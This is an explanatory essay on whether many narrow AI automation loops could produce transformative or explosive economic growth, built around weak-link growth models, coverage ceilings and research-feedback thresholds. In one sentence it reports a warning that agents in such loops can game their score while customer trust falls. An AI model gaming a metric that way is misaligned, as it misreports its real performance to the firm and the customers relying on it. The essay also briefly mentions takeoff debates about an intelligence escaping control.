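# Whether many narrow automation loops can add up to an economic transformation

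## What the question asks

An optimization loop is an automatic cycle that proposes a change to one process, scores the result on a fixed metric, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. AI agents, which are programs built on language models, can run such cycles: they edit files, run tests and read the results without a person at each step. In spring 2026 Nate B. Jones, a commentator on the business uses of AI, gave the effect a name. In his newsletter essay *The $300 Overnight Loop That's About To Eat Your Competitive Advantage*, he described loops that close on particular business systems and improve them faster than the surrounding organisation can follow. He called this "a local hard takeoff, bounded to a domain, a metric, a sandbox". (A sandbox is a test environment walled off from the live system.)

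Older writing about AI uses "hard takeoff" for something much bigger than Jones does. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum for such debates, uses the term for an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, whose capability expands within minutes, days or months. "Local" also had a different meaning in that debate, where it described a takeoff that begins in one place and then overruns everything else. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single intelligence to outstrip the world's ability to control it, and that the economist Robin Hanson objected that no one project would get so far ahead of the rest. Jones's takeoff stays where it began, and he says plainly that he does not mean an intelligence explosion.

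Jones forecasts that teams that can define "better" clearly enough for a machine will pull away from competing teams that can't. The forecast doesn't cover what happens when thousands of firms run narrow automation loops at once. Economists would want to know whether a portfolio, meaning all the loops a firm or an economy runs at a time, could produce gains on the scale of an industrial revolution even if each loop improves only its own process.

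### One loop, step by step

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to answer complaints. A text file holds the agent's instructions. The firm also has 500 old complaints on record, each with the resolution that an experienced employee thought right. A second agent now runs the loop:

1. It proposes a change. Having read the instructions and some recent failures, it adds a line telling the support agent to look up the delivery status before offering a refund.
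2. It runs the changed version. The support agent answers all 500 old complaints in a sandbox, within a fixed time.
3. It scores the result. A program counts how many answers match the employee's resolution, and finds 365 where the old instructions gave 355.
4. It keeps or discards the change. The score went up, so the new line stays and the next proposal starts from there. Had the score dropped, the old file would have come back.

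Lyall reports in *Karpathy's 630-line script points the way to self-improving AI agents* that Jones reduces the recipe to one editable surface, one metric and one time budget. The recipe is modelled on autoresearch, a script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 to tune the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, quotes Karpathy's claim that agents can work this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy. If that is right, the supply of reliable, efficient metrics limits how far loops can spread, and Lyall relays Jones's view that most teams struggle to write a reliable test of their own work.

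Kahn also reports that some critics saw little more in autoresearch than AutoML, the automated tuning of AI models that large laboratories have practised for years. *The Loop That Optimizes Anything*, a commentator's newsletter, concedes that varying something, measuring it and keeping what works is an old pattern, familiar from A/B tests (which show two versions of a page to different customers). It says the new part is that a language model writes the next candidate, which a person had to do in earlier loops. That seems a fair description. It also means that firms have long run weaker loops, so we can learn something about portfolios of loops from their experience.

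The retailer's loop is domain-bounded because it has one process, one metric and one set of things it may change. The language model inside the loop may be able to do many other things, but the loop's permissions and metric limit what it does. If most complaints are about late parcels, the loop can edit the instruction file to produce better apologies, but it can't make the delivery van leave earlier.

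Jones also says that the improvements compound, which is true in a limited sense. Twenty kept changes worth half a percent each produce a total gain of about 10.5 percent, slightly more than their sum. But the agent that proposes the changes is no better at proposing them after the twentieth than before the first. The difference between accumulating gains and a rising rate of gain matters a good deal for a whole economy.

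### From a better process to more output

Most processes show *diminishing returns*, meaning each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whole fields of research seem to share the problem. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research effort produces, halves about every 13 years. At that rate, steady progress requires doubling the effort every 13 years. Loops can supply much more effort. Lyall gives a figure of about a hundred experiments overnight, compared with eight to ten in a working day for a productive human researcher. But faster experiments don't increase the number of improvements available, so those improvements may just run low sooner.

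*Coverage* is the share of total cost or working time spent on processes that a loop improves. When coverage is low, even a large improvement to a process has little effect on the firm as a whole. If handling complaints accounts for 4 percent of the retailer's costs and the loop makes it a quarter cheaper, total costs fall by 1 percent.

*Pass-through* is the part of a local gain that shows up in the output of the whole firm or economy. It can fail in several ways. The support team may have spare hours that nobody uses. The metric may also be poor. Lyall reports Jones's warning that agents can game a score, so that it rises while customers' trust falls. And some gains to a firm are not gains to the economy. *Karpathy's Agent Ran 700 Experiments While He Slept. It's Coming For You* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode by Jones, names pricing among the systems that suit a loop. A better pricing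 rule may raise the retailer's profit by charging some customers more or by winning orders from a rival, but neither increases the amount of goods produced. The competitive advantage Jones describes may therefore not raise national output, since it can come entirely at competitors' expense.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. If a 1 percent cut in delivery charges brings 2 percent more orders, the elasticity of orders with respect to the charge is 2, ignoring the minus sign. The *elasticity of substitution* between two tasks is a measure of how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Economists calculate it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Chat support and telephone support substitute well, so if chat becomes cheaper, the retailer will move much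 of its support there. Support and delivery substitute poorly, because customers still need their parcels however good the support is.

When the elasticity is below one, economists call the tasks complements. The task that gets cheaper then takes a shrinking share of total spending, so a successful loop reduces its own coverage. In the example above, complaints fall from 4 percent of the retailer's costs to about 3, and the next 25 percent cut saves less than the first. A necessary task that improves slowly becomes a weak link, which limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

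*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes its growth as the part of a rise in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. If the retailer settles more complaints than last year with the same staff and servers, TFP has risen, but if it does so because it bought more servers, the increase comes mostly from capital. *AI and the Economy* treats AI as able to raise output both as an additional form of capital and as a source of TFP growth. Loops could also do both, because the computers they run on are capital and the improvements they find raise TFP.

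### Three bars for "transformative"

The common definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It covers AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose the term partly because it doesn't require generality. He wrote that AI could qualify by outperforming humans in a relatively small number of domains, but he had in mind powerful ones, such as reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. His definition would also cover a transformation brought about by ten thousand loops for tasks like complaint handling and stock control, but it gives no reason to think that such a transformation is likely.

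Other definitions would prejudge the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reserves the term "transformative AI" for a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. A portfolio of loops would have to cover every task to qualify, so one that tripled world output but left nursing to people would fail. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) counts AI as transformative if it breaks either the stable growth of output per head or labour's stable share of income. That definition is too easy to meet here, because loops could do so by moving income from workers to owners with little extra output.

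Karnofsky's definition has the opposite weakness. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most readers underestimate how large a change it describes. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than that from the Black Death or the two world wars. He noted that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller. His comparison shows how large the change must be but not how fast it must happen, so numerical thresholds are helpful.

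The lowest bar for an economic transformation is a large one-time rise in output, after which the economy grows at its old rate. A 20 percent rise spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to growth in each of those years, and nothing afterwards. That would be a valuable gain, but it would not amount to a second industrial revolution.

A much higher bar is growth of 10 percent a year or more for a decade. At 10 percent, output grows to 2.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent. To close that gap with one-time gains, loops would have to more than double output within ten years, on top of ordinary growth. Suppose they made half of all work cost nothing, and the freed people and machines moved to the other half. If the economy needs both halves in fixed proportions, output would double, which still falls short. Some writers set the bar even higher.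 *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls growth of 20 percent a year or more "explosive", and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* suggests 30 percent in a single year as a rough sign that a takeoff has happened.

A singularity, in growth theory, is output that reaches infinity at a finite date. Steady growth never does this, however fast it is. The growth rate itself has to keep rising as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version,

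growth rate = g × (Y / Y₀)^ε

where Y is output, Y₀ is output today, g is today's growth rate, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output. If ε is zero, growth stays at g for ever. If ε is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g) years. With growth of 2 percent today, that is 100 years when ε is 0.5 and 50 years when ε is 1. If ε is negative, growth fades.

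Real economies don't produce infinite output. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists possible obstacles, including the supply of energy, the quality of the electric grid and limits to how small chips can get. By the time output in the equation reaches infinity, the equation has stopped describing a real economy. But the sign of ε still determines whether a real economy's growth speeds up or slows down as the economy expands.

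### How loops can be linked

Automation loops with nothing in common would produce separate gains. But loops can be connected, and different connections could have different effects.

The weakest connection between loops is a shared output. The retailer runs separate loops on complaints, warehouse picking routes and stock forecasts. No loop uses another's findings, but all of them contribute to getting parcels to customers. How much the total output changes depends on coverage, pass-through and the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. Harm can also spread through this connection. Lyall relays Jones's warning that a bad change in one system can cascade into the processes connected to it.

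Know-how can also pass between loops, in two ways that are easy to confuse. In *level transfer*, an improvement found in one process gives another a one-time gain in performance. Suppose the support agent in the complaints loop makes fewer mistakes when it checks its answer against the order record before sending. The firm adds the same check to the agent that handles returns, which also gets better but doesn't improve any faster afterwards. In *rate transfer*, progress in one process makes another improve faster from then on. The retailer might, for example, use a loop to improve the agent that proposes changes in all its other loops. If that agent learns to waste fewer attempts, the complaints, warehouse and forecasting loops all improve faster. Karnofsky's systems for designing experiments would be rate transfer on a much larger scale, from one narrow activity to every industry that uses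 its results.

*Reinvestment* does not require know-how to pass from one loop to another. The complaints loop saves money, which buys computing to run loops on processes that had none. If each dollar spent on loops yields a lasting saving of 20 cents a year, and the firm reinvests all of it, its cumulative spending on loops grows by 20 percent a year for as long as the return on new spending stays at 20 cents. A firm that starts with its most promising processes should expect that return to fall as it moves to less promising ones. Growth accelerates only if something raises the return.

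The answer may therefore differ for each link and each bar. With wide coverage and decent pass-through, loops that merely share an output could produce a large one-time rise, and level transfer would make it larger. To sustain a decade of 10 percent growth, the loops would have to keep finding big improvements across most of the economy year after year. Evidence about copied tricks, however plentiful, would not show that a singularity is possible, since each trick raises the level of output without changing its growth rate. Rate transfer and reinvestment are the links that might produce one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model close relatives of both: a technological feedback, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.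 They find that growth keeps accelerating if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

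## Growth models in which separate gains only add up

Suppose that loops lack both of the feedbacks that Davidson and colleagues model, so that one loop's findings don't help another and firms don't spend the savings on more loops. A portfolio of loops is then a large number of separate improvements that contribute to the same output. Economists have been adding up such improvements for decades, and they disagree more about which numbers to use than about the method.

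### Small gains and large gains

The standard rule for small gains is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by the gain multiplied by the activity's share. A task's share is its fraction of total cost, while the share of an industry that sells to other industries is its sales divided by GDP. If tasks that account for 20 percent of costs become 1 percent more productive, output rises by 0.2 percent. Because only the share and the size of the gain matter, equal small gains in electricity and advertising would count equally if the two industries had equal sales, even though a week without electricity would be much worse than a week without advertising.

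This makes small loops easy to add up, however narrow each one is. Ten thousand loops, each on a process that accounts for 0.005 percent of national costs, would together cover half the economy. If each loop made its process 10 percent more productive, output would rise by about 5 percent.

The rule fails for large gains because the shares change as the gains arrive. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this for a research budget split between tasks done by machines and tasks done by people. Slightly better machines speed up research in proportion to the machines' share of spending. When the tasks are complements, that share falls as the machines improve, and it rises when machines take over more tasks.

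A tenfold gain in tasks with a 20 percent share would multiply output by 10^0.2, or 1.58, if that share stayed constant. When tasks are complements, the true figure is much lower.

### The ceiling that coverage sets

How much lower is easiest to see when tasks are strict complements, which means that production needs them in fixed proportions and the elasticity of substitution is zero. Let s be coverage, and let loops make the covered tasks k times cheaper. The economy can now produce its old output with a fraction 1 − s + s/k of its old resources. If the freed people and machines can move to wherever they are needed, output is multiplied by

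1 / (1 − s + s/k)

As k grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − s). Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on a program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster.

The arithmetic in the table is illustrative and does not come from a published model. The assumptions are that loops make all covered tasks ten times cheaper over ten years and that every local gain passes through to national output.

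| Coverage | Output after ten years | Added growth per year | Ceiling if covered tasks become free | Ceiling if freed resources cannot move (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 2.0% | 1.25 times | 1.10 times |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 6.2% | 2 times | 1.35 times |
| 80% | 3.57 times | 13.6% | 5 times | 1.99 times |

At 20 percent coverage, the economy gets a large one-time rise, which meets the lowest bar for a transformation. At 80 percent, it passes the bar of 10 percent growth a year for a decade, even with no transfer between processes. If ordinary growth of 2 percent a year also continues, about 59 percent coverage is enough to pass the 10 percent bar. With that ordinary growth, the loops would still need to cover about 53 percent even if they made every covered task free.

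In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Cutting the cost of that work to a tenth would multiply output by 1.43, or 3.6 percent a year over a decade. To reach the second bar, loops would have to extend well beyond office work, into areas such as construction, transport and care.

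The gain also depends on how much the loops cut costs. If they made every process in the economy a quarter cheaper, as in the retailer's complaints department, output would rise by a third and then stop rising.

Fixed coverage also can't sustain growth. Suppose that at 80 percent coverage the loops produce another tenfold cut in the second decade. Output rises from 3.57 to 4.81 times its original level, which is only 3 percent a year, because the covered tasks had already fallen to 29 percent of costs. A third tenfold cut adds about 0.4 percent a year. So a portfolio with fixed coverage cannot produce a singularity, however fast its loops run.

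The last column of the table comes from a formula by Jones and Tonetti, and it shows how much the gains from automation depend on whether resources can move between tasks. The formula gives the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while the people and machines in all the other tasks stay where they were. Output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the automated tasks' share of GDP and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for cognitive work, which makes up a third of GDP, would raise output by 19 percent. If the office workers could move to other tasks, the same automation at the same elasticity would raise output by about 78 percent.

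Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, cites a similar figure from an essay by Charles Jones in that journal: replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives this number when σ is 0.2. If the freed resources could move to other work, GDP would instead rise to about 2.4 times its old level. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for the first year or so, because a software tester can't quickly become an electrician. Over a decade, it seems too pessimistic to assume that half of the economy's resources would sit idle.

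### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti mainly study the past. They model the economy as a large set of complementary tasks. Within each task, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task and people hardly do.

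This gives an equation for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is workers' improvement at their tasks plus anything that raises productivity everywhere. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and that the baseline was slightly below zero. By these estimates, improvements in machines account for all of the TFP growth.

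They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical pace in the tasks they already did. They find that at least 87 percent of the later TFP growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, because machines would have become extremely cheap at a fixed list of things and people would have spent nearly all their money on the rest. Further improvement in the machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

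Some loops are like the machines in the frozen economy. A loop that tunes a pricing rule, for example, improves something a computer already does, and the better the loop works, the less that process matters to total cost. Other loops extend coverage by improving an agent until it can take over a task from people. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the past, the number of new processes that loops reach each year matters more than how fast each loop improves its own process.

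Their estimates also show why a count of automated tasks is a poor measure of coverage. They estimate that machines performed about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. But machines' share of income in 2023 was only 42 percent. Similarly, a firm that reports loops on 80 percent of its processes may have loops covering much less than 80 percent of its costs.

The 87 percent figure depends on estimates made by an AI system. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks firms had automated, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research to construct one. It first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector, each of which people could in principle do. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines performed at points about a decade apart. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates, weighting every task equally. They call this measurement "heroic" and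 plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

The results are very sensitive to the pace of automation that the AI system reported. If the true pace was half as fast, the estimated lead of machines over workers drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the freezing calculation no longer gives a usable figure for private business. The lost growth also depends on the elasticity. At σ = 0.1 it is 57 percent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, which would mean that TFP fell after 1950 in the frozen scenario. The estimate has also changed between presentations. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

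Better evidence for the weak links doesn't depend on the AI system's answers. Computer chips hold about 50 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other things, firms would have shifted towards it and its share of income would have grown. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In their model, these are upper bounds on σ.

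### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add links that separate loops lack. Part of output pays for research, research adds to a common stock of ideas, and the ideas make machines better at every task. Automation therefore leads to more ideas and more automation. This setting is more favourable than a portfolio of unconnected loops, so the results serve as a generous comparison.

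In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if the growth rate had stayed constant.

In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth is then about 6 percent in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In a simple growth equation with the same strength of feedback, income would become infinite in about 23 years. The simulation takes about 40 because people still perform a shrinking set of essential tasks. If people must perform 3 percent of tasks forever, income never becomes infinite. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half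 a percent a year.

In their fast case, Jones and Tonetti assume that every industry matches the record of the best one, so nursing and plumbing would have to improve as computers did. This assumption makes the simulated economy begin in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the fast case should not be read as a forecast.

These numbers come from a March 2026 draft, which carries a warning that they may change, and they have since changed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones's (2026) slides for a talk in May, shows growth of 13.0 percent for 2040 in the fast case, compared with 9.6 percent in the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, cites the same 13 percent and an elasticity of 0.2. The slow case has been steadier, with a gain in income of 19 percent in Jones's February slides,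 13 percent in the March draft and 15 percent in the May slides. It seems safe to rely on the contrast between the two cases, but not on the date of the singularity.

In the essay that gave the talks their title, Charles Jones concludes that growth can accelerate, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In the slides he adds that making 17 links out of 20 infinitely strong can have modest effects. This is right if people and machines can't move to the other three links, but if they can, and the links cost the same, output could rise by a factor of 6.7.

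### Forecasts for the next decade

Near-term forecasts use smaller inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, these gains add up to less than 1 percent and about 7 percent, both well short of even a 20 percent one-time rise.

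Acemoglu's method is an application of Hulten's theorem. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take on by the average saving on those tasks. Anyone who accepts the method and wants a higher forecast has to argue for a larger share or a larger saving. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, gives reasons to keep both low: firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. To see how much the inputs matter, take a share of 5 percent and a saving of 15 percent. The product is 0.75 percent. With a share of 25 percent and a saving of 28 percent, it is 7 percent. (These are round numbers for illustration and are not the economists' own.)

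Weak links explain little of this disagreement. When the total saving is 7 percent of costs, the formula for strict complements gives a rise in output of 7.5 percent, almost the same as simple multiplication. The forecasts are low because their inputs are low, and those inputs date from before AI agents could run loops by themselves. This makes them a weak guide to how much cheaper such a process can get. They are more useful as a reminder that a firm may be able to automate a task and still find it isn't worth the expense.

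### Checking as the last weak link

A tenfold fall in costs assumes that somebody can check the work cheaply. When the retailer's agent answers a complaint, the firm still has to find out whether the answer was right. If checking by hand takes a tenth of the effort of the old job, the process can never get more than ten times cheaper, even if the agent is free. If checking takes a quarter of the old effort, the process can get at most four times cheaper, and at 80 percent coverage output rises to 2.5 times its old level instead of a possible five times. To pass the second bar at that coverage, with ordinary growth continuing, checking has to cost less than about a third of what the whole task used to cost.

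If the firm automates the checking as well, it has to decide whether the automatic checker is reliable, and at some point a person has to look. So checking will probably be among the last tasks that people hand over. The person also has to decide what counts as a good result. Charles Jones makes a similar point about research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

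The argument doesn't hold for every process. The retailer's employees worked out the right answers to 500 old complaints once, and the loop can score hundreds of proposals against them with almost no further work. But a change can cause problems that the score doesn't measure. If the new instructions slowly annoy good customers, the firm may learn of it only when they fail to come back a year later, and more computing can't shorten that wait. Checking is therefore likely to remain a bottleneck where results arrive late or old test cases go out of date, and perhaps where reviewers can't keep up with the volume, as with code review in some software firms.

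### Replies to the weak-link argument

Questions like these explain much of the wider dispute about AI and growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, more than about the pace of AI progress.

Some critics think that automation will reach the weak links much sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That seems overstated, because Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and an energy shortage would also be a weak link. More importantly, the forecast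 relies on AI whose learning carries over from one task to another. If it comes true, general systems will have removed the weak links, and we will have learned little about what separate narrow loops could do.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises an objection that applies better to narrow loops. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks together, but firms have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. A retailer whose costs are mostly delivery will look for loops that improve delivery. Coey also points out that people and machines often do a task jointly, so better tools might raise a nurse's productivity even if nobody ever automates nursing.

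*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives the idea of directed effort some formal support. In the model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. When tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. This spread outweighs the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take up a growing share of spending.

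The main question is whether effort can produce progress in the tasks that need it. A retailer can easily give an automation loop a metric for delivery times, but a hospital would struggle to measure whether a nurse comforted a frightened patient. If the tasks that stay expensive are mostly those without good metrics, applying more loops to them won't help much.

People may also switch to goods with fewer weak links. If AI tutoring becomes very cheap and classroom teaching doesn't, some families will buy more tutoring and less teaching. Spending then moves towards the covered tasks, so coverage rises without further automation. The falling income share of computers is evidence that, on balance, this hasn't happened with computing since 2000. But it is weak evidence about AI, because a good tutoring program is a much closer substitute for a teacher than a faster chip is.

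Finally, the elasticity may rise as firms reorganise. Better demand forecasts don't replace delivery vans in the short run. But over a few years, a retailer with excellent forecasts could keep stock closer to customers and run fewer vans, much as factories eventually changed their layouts to suit electric motors.

Loops would need less coverage if the elasticity were higher. In the earlier case of 50 percent coverage and a tenfold fall in costs, with resources free to move, output rises to 1.8 times its original level if the elasticity is zero, 2.1 times if it is 0.3, and 3.2 times if it is one. At an elasticity of one, making cognitive work alone ten times cheaper would be just enough for a decade of 10 percent growth a year, if ordinary growth continued. Jones and Tonetti cite no estimate that high, and they have since lowered the value in their own model from 0.3 to 0.2.

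## Growth models in which one process speeds up another

The gains in the last section run out because no loop's findings speed up another loop. In growth models that drop this assumption, activities that would each slow down alone can together produce a singularity if they speed each other up enough.

### Two processes that help each other

Suppose that two processes each have a loop and a fixed budget of computing. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for how productive the processes are. A simple way to write rate transfer between them is

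growth rate of A₁ = c₁ × A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^φ₁

growth rate of A₂ = c₂ × A₂^(−β₂) × A₁^φ₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The β (beta) terms are diminishing returns: when a process gets 1 percent better, its own growth rate falls by β percent. The φ (phi) terms are rate transfer: when the other process gets 1 percent better, the growth rate rises by φ percent.

Without transfer, a process slows down as it improves whenever β is above zero, as it is for most processes.

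Now call the two growth rates g₁ and g₂. Transfer pushes g₁ up in proportion to φ₁g₂, and diminishing returns pull it down in proportion to β₁g₁. So g₁ rises if φ₁g₂ is bigger than β₁g₁, and by the same reasoning g₂ rises if φ₂g₁ is bigger than β₂g₂. For both to rise at once, the ratio g₂/g₁ must be above β₁/φ₁ and below φ₂/β₂. Such a ratio exists only if

φ₁ × φ₂ > β₁ × β₂

When this condition holds, the ratio of the two growth rates moves into the range, both rates keep rising, and productivity reaches infinity at a finite date. Both growth rates eventually decline if the product of the φs is smaller than the product of the βs.

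The table works through a symmetrical case, with β at 0.5 for both processes and growth of 10 percent a year at the start.

| Transfer in each direction | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 50 years | Productivity after 10 years | Productivity after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 2.9% | 2.3 times | 12 times |
| φ = 0.4 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 2.6 times | 58 times |
| φ = 0.6 | 11.1% | 20% | 2.9 times | 1,024 times |

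At φ = 0.4 the product is 0.16, which is less than 0.25, so growth slows, though much less than it would without transfer. At φ = 0.6 the product is 0.36 and productivity becomes infinite after 100 years. During the first decade, the two cases would be hard to tell apart from the level of productivity alone.

The pair can explode only if transfer runs in both directions. If φ₂ is zero, the product is zero, however large φ₁ is. The retailer's loop for improving its proposing agent has this problem. A better proposer speeds up the complaints loop, but better answers to complaints don't improve the proposer. But strong transfer in one direction can make up for weak transfer in the other. With φ₁ at 2, a φ₂ of 0.15 is enough.

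### Research, machines and reinvestment

Davidson and colleagues build a general version of this model, with any number of research sectors. They calibrate it for the production of final output (ordinary goods and services), research on AI software, research on computer hardware, and research in general. Growth is explosive if

automated share of final output + 1 × automated share of software research + 5 × automated share of hardware research + 0.53 × automated share of general research > 1

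If AI does the same share of the work in all four places, the threshold is 1 divided by 7.53, or about 13 percent.

A simple version of the sum of shares follows from the two-process condition, although a sum of shares looks very different from a product of φs. In this version, one process is research and the other is the growth of the stock of machines, which firms pay for out of their output.

- When technology gets 1 percent better, output rises by 1 percent, and so does investment in machines. The machines' φ is therefore 1.
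- If machines do a share *a* of the work of production, 1 percent more machines yields only *a* percent more output. Investment then falls by 1 − *a* percent relative to the stock it adds to, so the machines' β is 1 − *a*.
- If machines do a share *b* of the work of research, 1 percent more machines yields *b* percent more research. The φ for research is therefore *b*, if we ignore duplicated effort.

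The pair explodes if *b* × 1 is greater than β × (1 − *a*), where β is diminishing returns in research. Rearranged, this is

*a* + *b*/β > 1

In this simple version, the weight on a research field is 1/β. Hardware has a weight of 5, which means a β of 0.2, so hardware research gets only slightly harder as it goes on. General research has a weight of 0.53, which means a β of about 1.9, so it gets much harder.

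If machines do no research, *b* is zero and *a* would have to exceed 100 percent to meet the condition, which is impossible. Firms that automate production and spend all the savings on more machines can therefore reach steady growth at best, and only once *a* reaches 100 percent. Loops for complaints, warehouse routes and prices all count towards *a*, so a portfolio made up only of such loops can't meet the condition, however many processes it covers.

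When some research is automated, last year's savings buy better chips as well as more of them, so each reinvested dollar returns much more. The retailer needed an increase like this to offset the falling return as it moved to less promising processes.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5 percent matters because software research has a weight of exactly 1, which only just reaches the threshold. The other sectors' weights add about 0.33, including 0.25 from hardware.

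Much of the difference between six years and the 100 years in the table comes from the starting speed. If productivity in the two processes with φ = 0.6 tripled in the first year instead of growing by 10 percent, it would reach infinity in about nine years. By some estimates, AI software improves about that fast.

The six-year result depends heavily on the weight for software, and Davidson and colleagues take the returns to software research from chess engines and computer vision. Both fields have clear metrics and long records, but they may be poor guides to research on language models. If the true weight were 0.5, the sum in the simulation would drop from 1.33 to 0.83 and there would be no singularity. The uniform threshold would rise only from 13 to 14 percent.

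Thirteen percent is also larger than it may seem. The condition is about work done by AI, whose productivity rises with better software and chips, and a share of work here means roughly a share of cost. For comparison, Jones and Tonetti, in the last section, put the share of income that goes to all computers at 3 percent.

### What every sector shares

The model's threshold is low because production, chip design, software research and general research all run on the same AI software and chips. When either improves, AI can do more work in every sector at once.

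Suppose the amount of work AI can do rises by 1 percent, with automation at the threshold of 13.3 percent in every sector. The extra research makes software 0.13 percent better and chips 0.67 percent better. Output also rises by 0.2 percent, partly because AI does more of the production and partly because general research advances, and the extra output pays for more chips. These gains add up to 1 percent, so the first increase in AI work leads to another of the same size. With slightly more automation, each increase would be larger than the last.

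The condition is much harder to meet if improvements don't carry over between sectors. The following arithmetic uses the published weights but isn't in the paper. If improvements in AI software didn't carry over, the software term would drop out and the uniform threshold would rise from 13 to about 15 percent. If improvements in chips didn't carry over either, only final output and general research would remain, with a combined weight of 1.53, and the threshold would be about 65 percent. Dropping a term entirely somewhat overstates the increase, because software that only one sector can use still helps that sector.

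So shared hardware matters far more than shared software in this calibration. Automating 20 percent of hardware research is enough to reach the threshold, even if people do all the work in the rest of the economy. This means a loop with a narrow domain can still have broad effects. A loop that arranges the components on a chip can be just as narrow in domain as one that edits instructions for a support agent, but every other loop may later run on that chip. On these weights, loops covering a fifth of chip research would do more to produce explosive growth than loops covering nearly all of retail.

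The result therefore depends on chips continuing to improve readily as research effort increases. If the weight were 2.5, hardware research would need 40 percent automation to reach the threshold alone, and the uniform threshold would be 20 percent. Physical limits could lower the weight further. Chip research also needs factories and experiments, so automating 20 percent of it by cost would take much more than automating a few well-chosen design tasks.

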